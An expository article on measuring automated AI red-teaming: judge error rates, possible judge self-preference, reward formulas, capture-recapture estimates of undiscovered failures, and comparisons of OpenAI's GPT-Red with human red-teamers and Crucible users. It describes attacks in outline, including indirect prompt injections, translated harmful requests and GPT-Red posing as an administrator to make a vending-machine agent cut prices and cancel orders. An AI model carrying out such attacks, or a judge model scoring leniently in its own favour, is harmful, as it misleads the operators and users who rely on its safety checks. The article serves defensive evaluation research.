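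Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results for one attack from Andriushchenko and colleagues. Its success rates were 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36%, respectively, with a ChatGPT judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack method, and checking that the requests are actually harmful. Neither step is necessary when red-teaming is meant to collect examples of failures rather than measure a rate.

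The judge's error rates can also change as the attacker is trained. In the invented example above, the goal, target and judge stayed the same, but the recorded rate rose while the true rate fell. To find out whether training improved the attacker, a developer needs to check the judge on attacks from both before and after training.

### One model as attacker and judge

Using one model as both attacker and judge saves the developer from hosting or paying for a second one. It also helps when few models are usable, since a safety-trained judge may refuse to assess harmful text or score it too low.

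When the same model writes the attacks and judges them, one gap in its knowledge can affect both roles. A model that wrongly classes two medicines as safe together would rarely write attacks about them, and during training the few attacks that led the target to call the combination safe would earn no reward. A different judge without this gap would reward those attacks and might lead the attacker to write more of them.

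*AgentRedBench* tested for this problem by having GPT-5.4 rescore 178 attempts in which Claude Haiku had been attacker, target and judge. The two judges agreed 92.1% of the time on whether there was any harm. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, Haiku had called the result harmless and GPT-5.4 called it a partial failure. The paper interprets this as the opposite of self-preference, because Haiku didn't exaggerate its own success as an attacker. But Haiku was also the target, so it may have been lenient towards its own answers. Rescoring also can't reveal attacks that Haiku never wrote.

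*X-AgentRed* (2026) tests personal AI agents that work across several online services. It compares two judges on the same scenarios and shows how much the choice of judge can matter.

| Target | Judge: GPT-5.6 | Judge: Opus 5 | Both judges | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.6% | 16.4% | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.4% | 28.8% | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.6% | 52.8% | 31.6% | 60.8% |
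| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.6% | 46.0% | 19.6% | 50.0% |

As a judge, GPT-5.6 recorded fewer failures than Opus 5 for every target except the Anthropic model, and the gap was widest for the OpenAI model. This pattern would fit judges being lenient towards models from their own developer, but four targets are too few to rule out other explanations.

*VirtualCrime* (2026) found no such leniency. Four judges scored eight attackers in simulated crimes, and the five pairings in which judge and attacker came from the same company looked no different from the other 27. In the only pairing of a model with itself, Doubao-1.6 scored its own runs 3.3 points above its average, while the other judges scored them 4.1 points above theirs. This is good evidence that models don't always favour themselves, but the test compares average scores, so it wouldn't detect a rare kind of failure that a model misses both as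 attacker and as judge.

### Fixed rules, several judges and human checks

If a program can verify success, for example by checking whether the target revealed a secret PIN or produced invalid data, the reward needn't depend on a language model's judgment. But the program will miss a PIN spelled out in a form nobody anticipated, and the Chinese example shows that an attacker can exploit a rule that is too broad. Many harms, such as bad medical advice, have no simple test. The generated criteria in Beutel and colleagues' system are more flexible because a language model applies them, but that brings back the model's errors.

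A carefully designed score can remove some false rewards and leave others. Bullwinkel and colleagues calculate the attack reward as

a × (c + d) / 200,

where a is how closely the answer addresses the goal, c is how harmful it is and d is how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. An answer on another subject earns nothing, which discourages the attacker from switching to an easier goal. But a harmless answer that addresses the goal in full detail can still earn half the maximum reward.

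Developers can also combine several judges, but they have to choose which error to reduce. In *X-AgentRed*, requiring both judges to agree lowers the recorded rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 28.4% to 7.6%. Used as a training reward, that rule would reward fewer false successes but would not reward any failure that either judge missed. Accepting either judge's decision would reward more real failures but also more false successes.

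Neither rule helps with an error that all the judges make. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Judges were 51% to 59% accurate on the whole balanced dataset, but 17% to 30% accurate on answers that all the other judges had misjudged.

A stricter judge involves a similar trade-off. Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false successes that Liu and colleagues confirmed at the bank, but it recognised only 66.5% of the failures that Opus recorded. Some of the rest may have been Opus's mistakes too. The team hasn't yet trained an attacker with Jev as the judge, so the effect on the attacks is unknown.

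To find successful attacks that the judge missed, people have to check a sample of the attempts it marked as failures. A sample of recorded successes reveals only false positives. If 1% of the attempts marked as failures were actually successes, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% were, the chance would be 26%. Sampling separately by language, topic and stage of training would improve the odds of finding kinds of attack that are rare overall.

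Reviewers may also need specialist knowledge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used automatic detectors for its new goals partly because judging whether the answers were harmful required expertise. A reviewer who doesn't know that two medicines interact will approve the same dangerous answer that the judge approved.

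## Checking an attacker against people and other attackers

A developer can't discover an attacker's blind spots from its log, because the log contains only what the attacker tried. A second attacker model or a team of people first has to find the failures it missed. The developer can then compare the two lists of failures.

Suppose an attacker finds 40 distinct failures in the article-summarising assistant. A second attacker finds 30, including 20 that the first attacker found. A human team also finds 30, but only 4 of them are among the first attacker's 40. The second attacker and the human team have the same score, but the second attacker adds 10 failures to the developer's list and the human team adds 26. The developer therefore learns more about what the first attacker missed from the overlap than from the scores.

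### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a tenth of the next catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The same reasoning works for failures. The second attacker's list contains 20 failures that the first attacker had found and 10 that it hadn't, which suggests that the first attacker finds about two thirds of all failures. If its 40 failures are two thirds of the total, the total is 60. In general,

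estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / overlap,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failures that the two searchers found. With the human team in place of the second attacker, the estimate is 40 × 30 / 4 = 300. The table shows how those 300 break down.

| | Human team found it | Human team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker found it | 4 | 36 |
| First attacker missed it | 26 | 234 (estimated) |

The assistant's true number of failures can't be both 60 and 300. The human team and the first attacker found 66 different failures between them, so 60 is too low.

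These figures are invented, and published uses of this estimate in red-teaming are hard to find. The most similar method is the running limit from Li and colleagues, which needs only one searcher. It limits the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure, whereas the two-searcher estimate is a number of failures, in which rare and common failures count equally.

### Why similar searchers give too low an estimate

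Suppose the assistant has 300 failures, but the kinds of attack that language models usually write can trigger only 60 of them. Working independently, one attacker finds 40 of those 60 and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, which is the correct number of failures that these attackers can find. It leaves out the other 240 because neither attacker ever finds one.

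To see the size of the error, let a and b be the chances that the two searchers find a given failure, and let N be the true total. For large numbers,

estimate ≈ N / [ 1 + covariance(a, b) / (average of a × average of b) ].

If the two searchers are likely to find the same failures, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, the averages are 40/300 and 30/300, and the covariance is four times their product, so the estimate is a fifth of the true total.

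The human team in the example finds one failure in ten, regardless of how easily a language model would find it. The covariance is then zero, and the formula gives the right answer even though the first attacker searches only a fifth of the failures. Only one of the two therefore needs to search evenly for the estimate to be accurate.

No real team searches that evenly. Some failures are easy for anyone to find, which makes the covariance positive and the estimate too low, even for searchers with little else in common. The estimate can also be too high if the developer shows the human team the attacker's log and asks for something new, because the team will then avoid what the attacker found. The overlap may even fall to zero, in which case the formula gives no estimate.

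The estimate is also imprecise because the overlap is only 4. If we treat the human team's 30 findings as a random sample of all failures, the 95% range for the total is about 135 to 750. With 3 failures in common instead of 4, the estimate would have been 400.

The developer also needs a rule for when two findings count as the same failure. If every prompt counts as a separate failure, two searchers will hardly ever agree and the estimate will be enormous. If failures are grouped only into broad categories such as "obeys hidden instructions", the searchers will agree on nearly everything. Li and colleagues suggest a fixed list of failure types or a threshold for similarity between outputs, in addition to their rule based on fixes. The developer should choose the rule before seeing the searchers' findings, because the choice can change the estimate more than another month of testing would.

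### GPT-Red against human attacks

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios it had not trained on, taken from a 2025 competition in which human red-teamers wrote indirect prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues removed the human attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers on 13%. Wallace and colleagues' paper describes the measure as an average attack success rate, so the 13% could be a share of human attempts rather than of scenarios.

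Access to the target explains part of the gap. When the ordinary GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as people. It did much better once it could test drafts on the target and revise them. GPT-Red could also test and revise its attacks, and it had trained for the task. To compare skill alone, the researchers would have had to give people and models the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

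Even if both figures are shares of scenarios, they don't show how many scenarios people and GPT-Red both succeeded on. The scenarios on which people succeeded could all be among the 16% on which GPT-Red failed, in which case people found a large set of failures that GPT-Red missed. GPT-Red could also have succeeded on every scenario that people did. Two attacks on the same scenario may exploit different weaknesses, so a full comparison would also have to examine how each attack worked.

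Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The comparison couldn't show whether people find new scenarios, because they and GPT-Red worked on the same fixed set. Showing whether people find new classes of attack would have required sorting both sets of attacks by class.

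Another of OpenAI's tests is more relevant to overlap. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, then replayed the competition's human attacks against it. The judge recorded one success, which turned out to be a mistake. GPT-Red may have found the weaknesses that the human attacks exploit, so that training on its attacks fixed them. But GPT-5.6 also had plenty of other safety training that could have had the same effect.

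The replayed attacks were also fixed, while GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 when OpenAI tested it in the same setting, where its success rate was below 4%. A person who could adapt their attacks too might have found something that the old ones didn't. Old human prompts are therefore a poor substitute for human red-teamers. If few of the old prompts work on a new model, that may be because developers have since trained against them.

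Wallace and colleagues note that another group independently discovered one of GPT-Red's attacks, which imitates the target's own reasoning. The weakness was serious, since OpenAI reports success rates above 95% for these attacks on GPT-5.1. The independent discovery suggests that real attackers could have found it too, but one shared finding isn't enough to estimate how many other weaknesses remain.

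According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, human testers still catch things GPT-Red misses, and GPT-Red is weak at long conversations and at hiding instructions in images. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red less in these two areas. A list of what the human testers caught would be better evidence of GPT-Red's blind spots than any success rate, especially if it showed whether GPT-Red found the same failures when OpenAI ran it again.

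### People who chose to automate

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a free online platform where people try to make protected language models reveal a secret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. They report a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. All the researchers worked at Dreadnode, the security firm that runs Crucible and develops automated red-teaming tools.

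These percentages are shares of cases. Each case is one user's work on one challenge, and it counts as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. The "automated" cases include many in which a person did part of the work by hand.

| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 160 | 76.9% |
| Some automated sessions, some manual | 187 | 63.1% |
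| Both of the above, reported as "automated" | 347 | 69.5% |

A session could count as "automated" whether a language model wrote the attacks or a script worked through a list of guesses. Mulla and colleagues inferred automation from signs such as very fast or very regular requests, and used two language models to help classify the sessions. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881. The team counted a session as automated if either model did, and acknowledges that this probably misclassified some manual work.

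Users chose whether to automate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People who write a program to attack a challenge may be more skilled or more determined than average, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes. Automated cases may therefore include more hard challenges, which would hide some of the benefit.

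Automated sessions were also far longer, averaging 472.5 attempts compared with 8.0 for manual ones. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, 8 attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always do so. In one session, a program reached the secret only on its 614th attempt. A manual user solved a different challenge on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a game. Manual successes usually took less time, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people solved easier challenges by hand before they had any reason to automate.

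Mulla and colleagues don't calculate the overlap, but they give results for each challenge. Manual users solved 28 of the 30 challenges, and users with some automation solved 29. Both groups solved 27. The two-searcher estimate is therefore

28 × 29 / 27 ≈ 30.1,

which is almost exactly the true number of challenges. That is less impressive than it seems, since each group had already solved nearly everything. Everyone also knew which 30 secrets to look for. A user who discovered an unrelated weakness in one of the models would have earned nothing for it, and it would not appear in these figures.

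The three challenges that only one group solved don't demonstrate a blind spot either, because so few people in the other group tried them that it could easily have missed a solution by chance. Only automation solved two of them, but about 17 people had tried one manually and about 4 had tried the other. Only manual users solved the third, which about two people had tried with automation.

### Contests over a fixed list of harms

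Crucible's fixed list of challenges is an example of a wider problem. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that contests between people and automated attackers measure how efficiently each side searches a set of harms that somebody has already chosen. They don't measure who would notice a harm missing from the set. An automated attacker can win every such contest and still be no help in finding missing harms.

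Gaikwad compares this with the history of cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system mainly by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that criminals exploited faulty software and careless procedures, and almost never broke the mathematics. According to Gaikwad, new kinds of attack, such as working out a secret key from how long a calculation takes, came from researchers with other backgrounds. Better versions of the existing mathematical tests would not have revealed these attacks.

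To look for a similar gap in AI testing, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into five other languages. The reported results cover 75 requests.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Tagalog | 5 |

A developer who tested these requests only in English would have found no failures. The study's significance test (p = 0.0013) overstates the evidence for a difference between languages, because it treats the 375 non-English answers as independent although they come from the same 75 requests. A small classifier judged the answers, and no native speakers checked its decisions. Gaikwad therefore presents the experiment as an existence proof and doesn't claim to know how much of the difference comes from poor translation or classifier errors.

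The experiment also complicates the argument that automation can't expand the list of harms. Once Gaikwad had chosen the languages, software did the translating and judging on a laptop in about two hours. A language model could probably have suggested the same five languages if someone had asked it what an English test might miss. A model would find it harder to suggest a harm that depends on local slang or politics and rarely appears in its training data. Gaikwad says it would count against the argument if an automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list found such harms as often as local people do.

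How well people fill these gaps depends on whom the developer recruits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's composition and instructions can affect which risks it covers. A team of English-speaking security engineers may share many of an attacker model's gaps. If so, their findings will overlap heavily with the model's, and the two-searcher estimate will be too low, as with two similar models.

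### What human red-teamers report

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 participants, 11 had high expectations of automated tools but didn't rely on them. Participants complained that the tools performed poorly, gave inaccurate results or didn't suit the work. One participant, who tested a system that comments on social media posts, said that some harmful content still needed manual review because the tools couldn't judge it accurately.

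The practitioners were few and mostly young, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The study records their opinions of the tools but doesn't test whether they were right. It also predates GPT-Red, so their complaints may not apply to the strongest attackers of 2026. Even so, a tool that finds many failures in a published evaluation is of little use to a team if it doesn't suit their system.

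The interviews also show that human red-teamers can be as confined to a list as an automated attacker is to its goals. The participant who tested social media comments worked from an assigned list of keywords, and his team's discussions didn't go beyond it. Another tested a government chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms.

One participant said red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws related to that training, which makes them less creative. This resembles the argument about related attacker models, except that the red-teamers share knowledge with the developers rather than training data. Few of the teams used research on actual users to decide which harms to look for.

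Organisations can also discourage people from looking further. Eleven participants said red-teaming often began only after the software was finished, when fixing a serious flaw would be expensive. One team found it could pause the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, and its leaders eventually ordered it to stop the attacks. Another participant's manager hinted the red team should let the defenders win. If a team stops early or leaves a known failure out of its report, a comparison with an attacker model will underestimate what people can find.

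### Dividing the work

Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had already combined the two approaches. One needed a lot of convincing misinformation to test a model and couldn't find enough online, so he collected a few good examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many ways. His whole team then adopted the method. Another participant wanted experts from different fields to write the first examples and principles for an automated tool, since a tool has nothing to build on in a new field.

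CSET describes a similar division of labor at the 2024 DEF CON event, where participants looked for ways a model departed from its published description. They chose which flaws to look for and used software called Inspect to run their prompts. Because a language model's answers vary, they had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad answer, and software makes the repetition much less tedious. People still had to judge whether a result counted as a flaw, and a team of judges spent the whole weekend reviewing the reports.

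Developers also use people to revise the list of goals. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company's staff set the first priorities and outside experts then refine or expand them. The company recruits people with different professional knowledge, languages and regional expertise, and its team can then turn their findings into automated tests for later models. Chouldechova and colleagues also consider manual work critical for discovering new kinds of attack, even as automation becomes more common.

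Once people have chosen a target and decided what counts as harm, an attacker model can do the repetitive work of finding a message that succeeds. OpenAI tested GPT-Red this way against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red was given three objectives, including cutting a price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. It practised on a simulation, then achieved all three on the real agent by posing as an administrator.

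There is little evidence on how much better a mixed team of people and programs performs. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising ideas and programs explore the variations. Yet in their data, users who combined manual and automated sessions solved fewer challenges than those who only automated. People may have switched methods when a challenge proved difficult, so this doesn't show that manual work lowers the success rate. A better test would randomly assign people, attacker models and mixed teams to the same targets, with equal budgets, and record which failures each group found.

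When people find a failure that the attacker missed, the developer can run the attacker again on the same goal to rule out chance, then once more with instructions that describe the attack family. If the description helps, the attacker could carry out such attacks but hardly ever proposed them. If it doesn't, the attacker may lack the skill or be refusing.

Human attention is the scarcest resource in these checks. Li and colleagues' method uses an inexpensive automatic judge for some of the answers, so people have fewer to label and the statistical guarantee still holds. However, OpenAI warns that as models become more capable, people will need more specialist knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer.

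Sharing results helps a mixed team find more failures, but it makes the two-searcher estimate unusable because each side's choices then depend on what the other has found. A developer who wants both the estimate and the benefit of sharing can have the people and the attacker model search separately, measure the overlap, and then have them share findings and continue together.
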